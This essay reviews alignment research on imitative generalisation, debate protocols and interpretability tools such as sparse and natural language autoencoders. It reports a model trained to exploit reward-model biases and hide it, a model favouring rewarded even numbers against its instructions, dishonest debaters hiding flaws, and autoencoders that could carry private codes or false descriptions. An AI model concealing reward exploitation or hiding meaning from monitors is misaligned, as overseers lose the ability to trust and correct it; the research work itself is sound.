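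While preparing the study, the researchers found a problem that is more worrying for imitative generalisation. Some of the explanations that language-model judges had scored highest ignored the structure of the circuit, which is a critical error. The researchers caught it because they already understood the program, but overseers who need a language model to explain z would often lack that understanding.

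Names are another weak point. When Ai and colleagues replaced the names in the learned rules with meaningless ones, explanations that language models wrote on their own got lower scores, which suggests that the models relied on the names more than on the logic. People do this too, but names don't affect how a program runs. A function that counts white pixels gives the same output whether it is called "looks_like_a_wolf" or "count_white_pixels". The likelihood is therefore the same for both names, but a prior based on a quick reading would favour the misleading one.

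All of these programs also depend on someone or something else to describe the world in symbols. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used a tool that reads the positions of objects from the game's memory, and had to repair it by hand for each game. No one knows a short program that gets from the pixels of a photograph to "wolf-like". *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) tests its programs with both perfect descriptions of the scene and descriptions extracted from images, so that mistakes in perception don't count against the rules. *Code World Model* (2026) goes from symbols to images instead, using code to govern what happens in a scene and a neural network to draw it.

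A program for dog breeds could use the same combination. Its main rule might be a single readable line that calls "looks_like_a_wolf", a function implemented as a neural network. The network's weights could then contain the snow rule, and people could not find it by reading the program.

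## A very long text stored in a compact code

Describing in words what "looks_like_a_wolf" computes would leave nothing hidden in a network's weights, but the description could be far too long to read or even store. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano expected that a text expressing complex beliefs might be many orders of magnitude larger than the network making the predictions.

Christiano proposed that a model, called M here, hold z implicitly and produce whichever part a reader asked for, so that the whole text would never be written out.

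### Unpacking z one step at a time

In the simplest version, M receives a number i and returns the i-th word of z. A text of trillions of words then takes up no more space than M's weights. Christiano doubted that this would work for flat text, because M's task would be too hard. Words in a flat text can be located only by their position. To produce word number 600 billion, M has to determine which sentence falls there, and one extra sentence near the beginning would shift everything after it. A reader who wants the entry on huskies would also have to find out where it starts.

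He was more hopeful about a tree, in which each description unpacks into slightly simpler ones until the pieces are simple enough for a person to read. M then has to do only one step of unpacking at a time. An earlier idea of his, approval-maximising representations, offers a way to build such a tree from snippets of English that take five seconds to read:

1. A message consists of one snippet and a list of further messages that it can refer to, with up to 1,000 snippets in all.
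2. An encoder compresses each message into a single symbol, and a decoder turns the symbol back into a message. People compare the message before and after, and their verdicts train both networks.
3. The symbols take the place of snippets at the next level, where a new encoder compresses messages of up to 1,000 symbols. People can't read the symbols, so they judge the results with help from models that have learned to work with them.

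A symbol at the fourth level stands for up to a trillion snippets, which would take one person about 158,000 years to read without a break.

Compression on this scale must lose some details. The encoder learns from the overseers' verdicts to drop those they don't expect to need. These could include a pattern in huskies' coats that nobody has noticed, even if an ordinary network would have learned and used it. Christiano wrote that it was completely unclear whether the proposal was realistic.

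### One photograph

Suppose a search has already found a four-level z, and a reader has to name the breed of a husky standing on grass.

1. M unpacks the top symbol into a message about recognising things in photographs. One of its branches covers dogs.
2. M unpacks that branch, which divides dogs by size and coat. The reader follows the one for large dogs with thick fur.
3. M unpacks this into a branch for each breed of that kind, including huskies and malamutes.
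4. M unpacks the husky branch into plain English. One snippet describes a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog. Another adds that most huskies in D stand on snow, but that the ground has no bearing on the breed.

The reader answers "husky". The branches are symbols until the last step, so a helping model has to describe each one in a line of English. At five seconds per branch, a person would need about five and a half hours to read every branch at all four steps. Two debaters could reduce this to a minute by quoting only the snippets that support their answers. If one cited the entry on malamutes, the other could cite a snippet about how malamutes and huskies differ. The person would read perhaps a dozen of the trillion snippets, which may well be enough for a question about one photograph.

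### A gradient over codes

So far, M produces a single fixed z. To make a search possible, Christiano gives M a second input, a vector c that selects which z it produces. The search is for the c whose text has the highest sum of log prior and log likelihoods. The imitations of the human prior and human likelihood can't process a trillion words, so they take c as input instead. The score therefore has a gradient with respect to c, and one small step in c can revise entries throughout the text. The search ends with c\*, and people read the corresponding text through M.

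M learns what different vectors should mean from examples of people coming up with hypotheses. Nobody can write a trillion-word example, so for a large z, M would have to imitate people working with AI help, through amplification. The scheme assumes that M is easy to learn compared with the rest of the training, and that its space of vectors is easier to search than the weights of a network. Christiano considered both assumptions quite plausible in 2020.

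Language models that revise prompts provide some evidence for the first hope, but the documents they write are a page or two long. When Christiano proposed training M by amplification, he acknowledged that it was an open problem in machine learning.

An experiment with single sentences bears on the second hope. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes how Bowman and colleagues trained a network to turn vectors into sentences, then moved in a straight line between the vectors for two sentences. The sentences along the way were almost always grammatical, and neighbouring ones often shared a topic and vocabulary. A gradient search needs this smoothness. But in one series "i can't do it" came immediately before "i can do it", so a small step can also reverse a claim.

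The vector c may also have to be much larger than "compact" suggests. M learns how people form hypotheses, not the labels in D, so those labels can influence z only through c. A vector of 1,000 16-bit numbers holds 16,000 bits. A network with a trillion weights may hold 3.6 trillion bits, and c would need 225 billion 16-bit numbers to hold as much. If each number in c stored no more than a weight does, c would need as many numbers as the network has weights. Some of the network's knowledge is common knowledge that M could learn from people, so c would have less to hold. The rest has to go into c, and searching over hundreds of billions of numbers has no obvious advantage over ordinary training.

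Another risk is that the likelihood model could use c in a way that doesn't match its text. The model takes the vector as input, just as GPT-2 took soft prompts whose nearest words spelled out an unrelated sentence. Christiano's safeguard is to train the likelihood model to answer as a person consulting M's text would. It needs to be accurate only near the current c, but the trainers would have to retrain it as the search moved.

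### The prior of a vast conjunction

Answering a question takes only a few snippets of z, but assigning Prior(z) means judging all of z. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to Barnes that he had no idea, even in theory, how to assign a prior to a conjunction of many big claims about the world. The prior can't be worked out piece by piece, because the parts of z may interact in arbitrarily complicated ways. Ngo added that people are bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, which he considered the main reason we need science.

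Barnes replied that science mostly collects data and measures likelihoods. She argued that choosing among theories that fit the data still takes a prior, and that nobody has a better one than the best judgement of people with AI help. If those people thought a neural network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. To deal with the conjunction, they would only have to judge whether a change made z more or less plausible. She was unsure how much of an obstacle would remain.

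Comparing two versions simplifies the problem. If a revision replaces one claim, the difference between the log priors depends only on how plausible the old and new claims are, given the rest of z. But the rest of z may be a trillion snippets, any of which might bear on the claim. A step in c also changes the text in many places at once, so people would have to judge millions of revisions together. Barnes's reply works best for a search that edits one passage at a time, the slow kind of search that the vector was meant to replace.

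On the most direct reading, Prior(z) is the probability that every claim in z is true. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out how small this becomes even when each claim is almost certain. For 1,000 independent claims with a probability of 0.99 each, it is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004.

The search only compares one z with another, so a low prior does no harm by itself. But the prior depends heavily on how the claims are related. If all 1,000 were rewordings of a single claim, they would be jointly true with a probability of 0.99, and the log prior would be about 10 nats higher than if they were independent. For a million claims, the difference would be about 10,000 nats. The entries about the wolf-like dog and about snow differed by only 15 nats, so a slight misjudgement of how the claims in z depend on one another could outweigh what people know about huskies.

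### Claims that shade into one another

People might manage if each claim depended on only a few others. In *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), Irving, in discussion with the alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, explains why a z produced by a neural network is unlikely to have this structure.

His example begins with "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". In the next statement the dog is "very similar to a wolf", then "big" replaces "large", then the dog is "closely related to wolves". Further small changes eventually lead to "Tomatoes are usually red". Suppose each statement has a probability of 0.9. The first four are almost always all true or all false, so the probability that all four are true is about 0.9. Adding the statement about tomatoes, which is nearly independent of them, lowers this to about 0.8.

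Smaller steps between huskies and tomatoes produce more statements that depend on the first one, so a few neighbours can't account for all of its dependencies. The series also doesn't divide naturally into independent groups, because a statement near any dividing line is related to statements on both sides. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that there are only finitely many sentences of a given length. Even so, a statement could easily have tens or hundreds of close relatives, more than a person can weigh at once.

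Bowman's reversed sentences cause a different problem. If M could produce both "i can't do it" and "i can do it" about the same task, one of its claims would have to be false, so the prior of the whole would be zero. Attaching a probability to each claim would avoid this but make the plausibility of the whole even harder to define.

Irving hoped a weaker condition might be enough. His "n-way assumption" is that Prior(z) can be calculated from the probabilities of all groups of n statements. A continuous random walk meets this condition with n = 2. Once its position at noon is known, its path in the morning gives no further information about its path in the afternoon. The relations between pairs of moments therefore determine the probabilities of whole paths, even though every moment is related to every other. If z were like this, people could judge statements two at a time, and Prior(z) could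 be calculated from their judgments.

### Why small groups can mislead

*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that the assumption can't be true in general. Each claim in the table is that the roll is one of two numbers.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} |
| Probability of each claim | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of each pair | 1/4 | 1/4 |
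| Probability of all three | 1/4 | 0 |

In the first set, a roll of 1 makes all three claims true. In the second, any two claims share one number, but no number belongs to all three. Someone who checked every claim and every pair would find no difference between the sets. A dishonest debater could therefore cite facts about pairs as evidence that an impossible set of claims has a probability of 1/4.

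Checking larger groups doesn't remove the problem. For example, when ten fair coins are tossed, there could be one claim per coin that it lands heads, and an eleventh claim that the number of heads is even. Each group of ten claims has a 1 in 1,024 probability of being jointly true, and so does the full set of eleven. If the eleventh claim is instead that the number of heads is odd, every group of ten or fewer has the same probability as before, but the eleven can't all be true. The same construction works for any group size.

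Claims about dogs may seldom fit together in such a contrived way, but Shah worried that increasingly capable debaters would eventually find the cases where they do. He suggested showing that no such deceptive arguments exist, showing that a slightly wrong prior does no harm, or raising n as the models improve. Irving preferred a softened form of the first option, though he allowed that the whole scheme might not work. An assumption that is only approximately true can still be safe if the rest of the system has enough slack. He compared this to numerical software, where a proof can limit the effect of rounding errors for every possible input, so that no amount of intelligence will find an input that breaks the limit. Providing the same kind of slack for z would require knowing how badly the n-way assumption can fail.

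Shah also thought an ordinary debate could estimate Prior(z). Suppose one debater estimates it at 10^−30, the product of 10^−13 for the first half of the text and 10^−17 for the second half given the first. The other debater agrees on the first half but estimates the second at 10^−11, which makes the whole 10^−24. They split the disputed half in two and repeat the process until they disagree about a single sentence. Even a text of a trillion sentences needs only about 40 splits.

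Irving objected that the person at the end looks at only one or two statements, so the procedure already assumes that pairs are enough. Shah answered that the last question is how plausible one sentence is given all the others, and that debaters could quote from the others as they would from any large source. But neither could say what that debate would look like or whether a person could check it. Irving took this as evidence that a workable version might not exist, or would at least take work to find.

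Some errors are also spread too widely to appear in any one debate. Irving calls one example "lie via normalization". Suppose z divides the possible average weights of adult huskies into 100 narrow ranges. A debater could defend a probability of 5% for whichever range comes up. Each defence might sound reasonable, even though the probabilities add up to 500%. Irving thought that a working version of imitative generalisation would have to sample many ranges, notice that the total was too high and lower it, which ordinary debate does not do. Hubinger suggested letting a debater cite what the opponent would have said in answer to a different question. This helps when two or three quotations are enough to expose the inconsistency, but not when exposing it takes all 100.

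### Flaws that nobody can find

Later work on debate deals with a closely related danger called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can divide an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can tell which part is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows the number isn't prime. A debater who claims it is prime can divide all the smaller numbers into intervals and assert that none of them contains a factor. One assertion is false, but to find it the opponent would have to factor the number, which may be practically impossible. A z with a trillion claims could hide a falsehood in the same way.

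In their protocol, one model, the prover, divides the question into parts, and another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a part whose probability it claims is too high or too low, and divides that part in turn. It gains reward if it named the right direction and loses reward if it didn't, in proportion to the size of the estimator's error. That error is measured against the estimator's next probability in the early rounds, and against a human judgement in the last. If one part in 100 is false and neither model can tell which, the estimator gives each part a 1% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a part whose estimate is only slightly off, so it gains very little from the hidden flaw.

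Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover. The bound grows exponentially with the number of parts in each division, so that number must be small. For the 1,000 branches of Christiano's messages, the bound includes a factor with more than 900 digits.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only with stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion requires all n parts to be true, ρ is n, because a single error is enough to change it. The protocol will reject an unstable argument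 even if it is correct. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the second debater no longer has to estimate anything. The first debater divides the question into parts and states which are true. The second either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, which wins the debate, or picks a part at random for further division, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If the original answer was wrong, each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of selecting a false statement. After d rounds, the chance of exposing the error is at least ρ^−d, so repeating the debate somewhat more than ρ^d times will almost certainly expose it. This guarantee holds for each question,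 not only on average.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can query but not inspect. Such a protocol needs on the order of ρ^d judgements to find the error.

This result is discouraging for the claim that everything in z is true, because people would have to make roughly as many judgements as z has claims, however the debaters arrange the tree. With 1,000 branches at each of four levels, ρ^d is 1,000^4, or a trillion. If the debaters instead split the text in half at each level, ρ is 2 and the tree has about 40 levels, and 2^40 is again about a trillion.

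A question about the size of Prior(z) can be more stable. Suppose z has a million claims, each of which lowers the log prior by 0.01 nats, and the debaters argue over whether the total penalty is below 20,000 nats. If no claim's penalty can exceed one nat, at least 10,000 of the stated penalties would have to be wrong to overturn the true answer. A randomly chosen penalty would then have at least a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, which corresponds to a ρ of 100. But if the question is whether one text beats another by 15 nats, and the differences are spread over a million claims, then 15 wrong penalties could be enough, and ρ rises to about 67,000. Debates of this kind could reject a wildly implausible z much more easily than they could choose between two similar ones, which a search must do many times.

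These calculations also assume that people can judge how plausible one claim is given all the rest. The theorems start with a division into parts that people can judge, and Irving's difficulty was that nobody has such a division for Prior(z). The newer protocols limit the damage from flaws that nobody can find and make precise the slack he had asked for, but they do not show how much the plausibility of one statement about huskies depends on a trillion others.

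### From a second model to the weights

About a year after proposing the scheme, Christiano wrote in a comment, quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, that he no longer favoured a z that was much bigger than a network and had to be distilled by another network. He now thought z would have to reflect "something more like the structure of the unaligned neural network", meaning the network that ordinary training on D produces. Irving had written in January 2021 that "z-is-weights is a likely endpoint", a similar view. On this view, statements would exist only when somebody asked for them, and M would have no separate object to reproduce.

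The earlier scheme had difficulties that make the change understandable. M and c together have to contain everything the ordinary network has learned, and M also has to translate it into words. Developers would be training a second network to hold knowledge that gradient descent had already put into the first, and training might not find the second as easily. The translation would also have to be faithful. Irving said Christiano hoped that amplification or debate could reproduce the network's structure almost exactly in a form people can follow. Irving himself thought this wasn't practical, and that the system would sometimes have to stop breaking a question down and report that it was uncertain.

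If z is the network's weights, the search is much closer to ordinary training, but people still have to understand what it finds. In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving expected the problem of small groups to return at that step. If some of what a network knows is statistical, even a perfect interpretability tool would need a simplifying assumption to convey it to a person. Judgements about a few statements at a time may be close enough to the truth for safety margins to cover the difference. If they aren't, developers need a way to make the model act only on the knowledge that people can interpret.

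## A neural network with written labels

Barnes's second candidate for z in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* is a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. For example, neuron 327 might be described as detecting dog ears, and the final neuron as detecting huskies. A reader who takes the notes as true can label a photograph by running the network and looking at the final neuron, but can also look at the neurons in between. If the ones for a fluffy coat, pointed ears and a tail are active, the photograph may well show a husky even if the final neuron is inactive.

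The search applies the human prior and the human likelihood to the weights and the notes together. Backpropagation can train the weights, which make up most of z, so only the notes need the slower search that text requires. Barnes would start from a network already trained on D, because it will contain useful features of dogs.

The notes can be far shorter than a translation of the whole network, since some parts can remain black boxes. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling photographs. Using only text, they would have to calculate where the edges are in each picture, pixel by pixel. If they had a network with labelled detectors for floppy ears and fluffy coats, they would only need to know which detectors are active.

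### A snow detector labelled "husky"

It is hard to make sure that the labels are true. If the search labels a snow detector as a husky detector, the network does just as well on D, where every husky stands on snow. Barnes relies on the human prior to reject such labels for not fitting the wiring.

A network with four units shows how this could work. Unit 1 adds up the brightness of the lower half of the picture and outputs 1 if there is snow. Unit 2 outputs 1 for pointed ears, and unit 3 for a thick coat. Unit 4 takes a weighted sum of these outputs and classifies the dog as a husky if the sum exceeds 0.9. Suppose every husky in D is pictured in snow and has pointed ears and a thick coat, while the other dogs are pictured without snow and have at most one of those two features.

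| Weights from units 1, 2, 3 | Label on unit 1 | Total for husky on snow | Total for husky on grass | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.1, 0.1 | snow | 1.2 | 0.2 | Snow alone is enough for "husky" |
| 1.0, 0.1, 0.1 | wolf-like face | 1.2 | 0.2 | Unit 1 only measures brightness |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 | snow | 1.3 | 1.2 | None that matters here |

All three versions label every photograph in D correctly, so the choice between them depends on the prior. A reader of the first version can see that snow is enough to activate the husky detector, even without the ears or coat, and can reject that version, as Barnes hopes. The prior's gradient can then lead the search to the third version. If the weights move in a straight line to that version, the network never mislabels a photograph in D on the way.

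The second version has the same weights as the first but a different label. Someone who looks only at the connections into unit 4 would find it sensible that a wolf-like face leads to "husky". The second version is also more harmful than the first. A reader who knows that unit 1 detects snow could still recognise a husky on grass from units 2 and 3, but a reader of the second version would believe that the dog's face was wrong.

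To catch the false label, people have to examine the connections into unit 1. These come straight from the pixels, which nobody can relabel. In a deeper network, the search could also rename the units below, perhaps to "pale muzzle" and "light fur", and the contradiction would appear only further down. People can be sure of finding it only if they can follow the connections to the pixels. A black box interrupts that check, so false labels are hardest to detect in the parts that Barnes would leave unexplained to save effort.

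People can still test a black box by its behaviour, for instance by showing it huskies on grass. But someone first has to suspect that snow matters and find photographs of huskies without snow or snow without huskies.

### Many labellings fit the same answers

Snow is one case of a general problem. If people check only the network's final answers, swapping the labels on its inner units doesn't change the fit to D. Three labels can be arranged on three units in six ways, and 1,000 labels on 1,000 units in about 10^2,568 ways. Similarly, in logic, a set of sentences usually has many interpretations that make every sentence true, and most of them have nothing to do with what the speaker meant.

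Checking more questions rules out some labellings, but people can check only questions they can already answer. In the extreme case, a system could predict which answer people will accept, then assign the network's units meanings that make that answer true. These labels would pass every check, but nobody would learn from them what the network represents.

Requiring labels to fit the wiring is a much stronger test, because each label then has to make sense next to many others. Its strength depends on what people know. Anyone can see that a network shouldn't classify a dog as a husky because of snow, but hardly anyone can judge which intermediate steps are plausible in predicting a protein's shape. A network may also use concepts that people have no words for.

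### Reading after training or during the search

Microscope AI is an older proposal by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher. Developers train a network in the usual way, use interpretability tools to study what it has learned, and apply that knowledge themselves without deploying the network. Barnes describes this as safer because nobody deploys anything resembling an agent, and because people can inspect every concept before relying on it and remove parts that look likely to generalise badly.

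OpenAI's Microscope, a collection of visualisations of every significant neuron and layer in several image networks, gives some idea of what a network with written labels could look like. Barnes reports that the team behind it learned a lot about identifying dog breeds from it, though she found it hard to tell whether such tools let a person use everything a network has learned.

Imitative generalisation would search directly for a network that people can read. The search can therefore choose the third version of the four-unit network over the first, whereas Microscope AI has to work with whatever training on D produces. But the search also rewards weights for looking plausible. For example, it could replace the connection of 1.0 from the snow detector with connections of 0.02 from 50 units that each respond to snow. The effect would be the same, but every connection would look negligible.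 Ordinary training might produce such an arrangement by accident, while a search against an imperfect imitation of the human prior would be pushed towards it.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if z has to be the network's weights, imitative generalisation may become a version of Microscope AI. Both then depend on how well people can label a trained network, which interpretability researchers have measured in several ways.

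### Labels for neurons and directions

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI automated the labelling of individual neurons in GPT-2. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the general procedure. A person or a model looks at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a label describing what those inputs have in common. The label's score depends on how well it predicts when the neuron will be active in other text.

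The OpenAI researchers acknowledged that this score can't distinguish what a neuron detects from something that occurs alongside it. If 1,000 photographs include 100 of huskies, all on snow, and five other snowy scenes, the label "husky" correctly predicts a snow detector's output for 995 of them. Such a label may fail as soon as the data change, which is when a reader of z needs it.

Because of superposition, most neurons have no accurate short label. A sparse autoencoder is a small network designed to separate the overlapping features. Its first part rewrites a model's activations, the numbers a layer computes for a given input, as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its second part rebuilds the activations from this combination. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and the use of few directions, but it doesn't reward directions that people can understand.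 People or models label the directions afterwards.

Accurate rebuilding also doesn't guarantee that the directions are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data whose true features were known in advance. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variance.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, but researchers can test whether the directions are useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model with 9 billion weights. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. Some requests included jailbreaks, text meant to get round a model's refusal to help, and the test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. The test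 set also included requests that looked harmful but weren't, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful sentence in capital letters.

The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. Smith and colleagues expected a detector built from a few meaningful directions to be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

| Detector | Training examples | New sources and jailbreaks |
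|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One direction from the autoencoder | Poor fit | Much worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 directions | Good fit | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on the rebuilt activations also did worse on the new data, so the autoencoder had probably lost information about harmful intent. If the same happens in z, a reader who sees only the labelled directions will miss some of the information in the network. Because of these results, Smith and colleagues gave lower priority to improving sparse autoencoders, though they still expected the tool to be useful for investigating odd behaviour.

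The researchers had used it that way themselves. From the directions, they found that the harmful and harmless requests in their training data differed in formatting, such as in whether they ended with brackets. This difference is a real counterpart of the snow rule, and they removed it before the comparison. The linear probes may have benefited from the cleaner data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could expose such accidental patterns about as well.

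### Testing labels by changing the network

An intervention can separate features that always occur together in the data. If someone switches off the real snow detector in the four-unit network, the first version stops recognising huskies on snow and the third version doesn't, whatever the unit's label says.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. They built a replacement model with 30 million features, which approximates some of the original's computations with parts that are easier to label. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others and drew the main connections as an attribution graph. They then used interventions to test their account of the original model.

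In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a route from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin", alongside a more direct route. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas in the original model and activated those for California, the model output "Sacramento". They had fixed the labels before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the result.

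This is good evidence for the label "Texas", at least in that prompt. But Lindsey and colleagues judged that they got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model didn't fully reproduce the original, so the researchers added error terms that nobody can interpret. They also copied the attention patterns, which move information between words, directly from the original. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention as well.

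A z with labels on this scale would still be long. At ten words each, labels for 30 million features would total 300 million words. One person would take ten years to read them, compared with up to 20,000 years for a full translation of a trillion weights. That estimate excludes the time needed to check the labels against the connections between features, many of which matter only for particular prompts.

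### Turning activations into sentences

A newer method describes activations in ordinary sentences instead of using the fixed dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model being studied. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from that description.

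Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.
2. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours the ones from which the reconstructor gets closest to the original. The reconstructor keeps training on the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from the style it learned in the first stage.

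The two copies learn to minimise the average of ‖h − R(e)‖², where h is the activation, e is the description and R(e) is the reconstructor's attempt to reproduce h. The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly. On three Claude models, this share was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after the second.

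This objective resembles the one in imitative generalisation. If the reconstructor's errors follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the log likelihood of the activation given the description is

log P(h | e) = −‖h − R(e)‖² / 2σ² + constant.

Reducing the error therefore raises the likelihood of the data for a reader who has the text. The penalty acts somewhat like a log prior, because it favours the kind of text the verbaliser wrote before reinforcement learning.

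The comparison also reveals two weaknesses. The penalty measures whether the writing is typical, not whether it is believable. The reconstructor, unlike the likelihood model in Barnes's scheme, trains on the correct answers, so it can learn what a phrase helps predict regardless of what the phrase means to a person, and it could develop a private code with the verbaliser.

### Hidden meaning in ordinary words

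One kind of code would use details that people ignore, such as the choice between "big" and "large". A text with 100 such choices could carry 100 bits without changing what it appears to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect didn't grow during training. In early runs without the first stage, however, the text sometimes became garbled while reconstruction improved, so the objective alone doesn't keep descriptions readable.

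Another kind of code would consist of clear but false statements. Suppose the verbaliser writes "a book about exercise" whenever a model is reading a blog post about exercise. The reconstructor can learn to read "book" as "blog post". The code would survive paraphrase and translation because they preserve the false claim: "livre" still means "book".

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that false descriptions can work nearly as well as more truthful ones. The researchers trained two autoencoders on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. In the first stage of training one of them, they told Claude to write false statements related to the text. Another Claude model then judged how many of the verbaliser's statements were true of the text.

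| First-stage descriptions | Variance explained after stage 1 | After stage 2 | True statements after stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction but left more than 99% of the statements false. It even made the ordinary autoencoder's statements less truthful. This is the same problem as with the mislabelled snow detector, where two sets of labels fit the data about equally well, so the score does not favour the true set.

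Irrelevant text disappeared much faster. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every description, the verbaliser dropped it within 100 training steps. The descriptions had a limit of 150 tokens, and a sentence that is always the same takes up room without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the activation does help the reconstructor, so the length limit doesn't remove it.

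The false descriptions still contained some true information. Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly even when told to lie, and descriptions of the ending alone explained 67% of the variance. The experiment also used one fairly small model and 20,000 documents. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, made more true statements. The text supported 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about details. But it explained only 61% of the variance, less than either version in the experiment.

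Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in descriptions of neighbouring words. Deleting true claims also hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. They could check only claims about the text, but the claims that matter most to an overseer are about what the model is thinking.

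Interventions provide some evidence about those. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and it nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to convert that edit into an adjustment to the activation, and applied the adjustment to the model. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice, but not that this result shows the activation to be a belief about rewards. The same adjustment could have the same effect if the activation represented the instructions, or simply a leaning towards even numbers.

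Other results disagree on how stable the words' meanings are. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions reflect relations between activations in word-analogy tests. This suggests a systematic mapping, although a code can be systematic too. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Anurin in which the reconstructor for one model could use descriptions written by the verbaliser for another, but with a drop in performance equivalent to losing roughly 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The meaning is therefore partly shared and partly specific to each pair of verbaliser and reconstructor. Anurin also found that the publicly available versions mostly summarise the input text, with many invented quotations, so a reader who already has the text learns little from these summaries.

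### Whether a reader can use the labels

Labels can be scored on how well they predict a neuron's activity, rebuild an activation or match the text. These scores measure how accurate or informative the labels are, but not whether they help a reader answer questions better, which the likelihood in imitative generalisation requires.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) come closer in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, where the reader is a language model. They asked Qwen3-8B to work out a blog author's age group, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. The model saw either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from when it read the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. The descriptions evidently made available something the model had represented but couldn't report.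 The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so these questions would be a poor test of hidden knowledge in a model like that.

All of Bazzani and Mossing's measures improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less helpful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. Training beyond the early steps hardly changed how well the descriptions revealed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Whether the hint caused the error is a question about what the model would have done without it, much like an overseer's question about what a husky detector would do without the snow.

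Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding statements that another model judged true and penalising those it judged false, which is close to adding a human prior on the labels. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, because vague statements are rarely false. Using it only for the last 50 steps made the descriptions substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other measures.

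In a more realistic test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a model with a hidden flaw to investigate. Its developers had trained it on documents about invented biases in the systems that score AI answers, then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The autoencoder's descriptions helped the agents connect odd behaviours to a common cause, but did not help them find significantly more of these behaviours.

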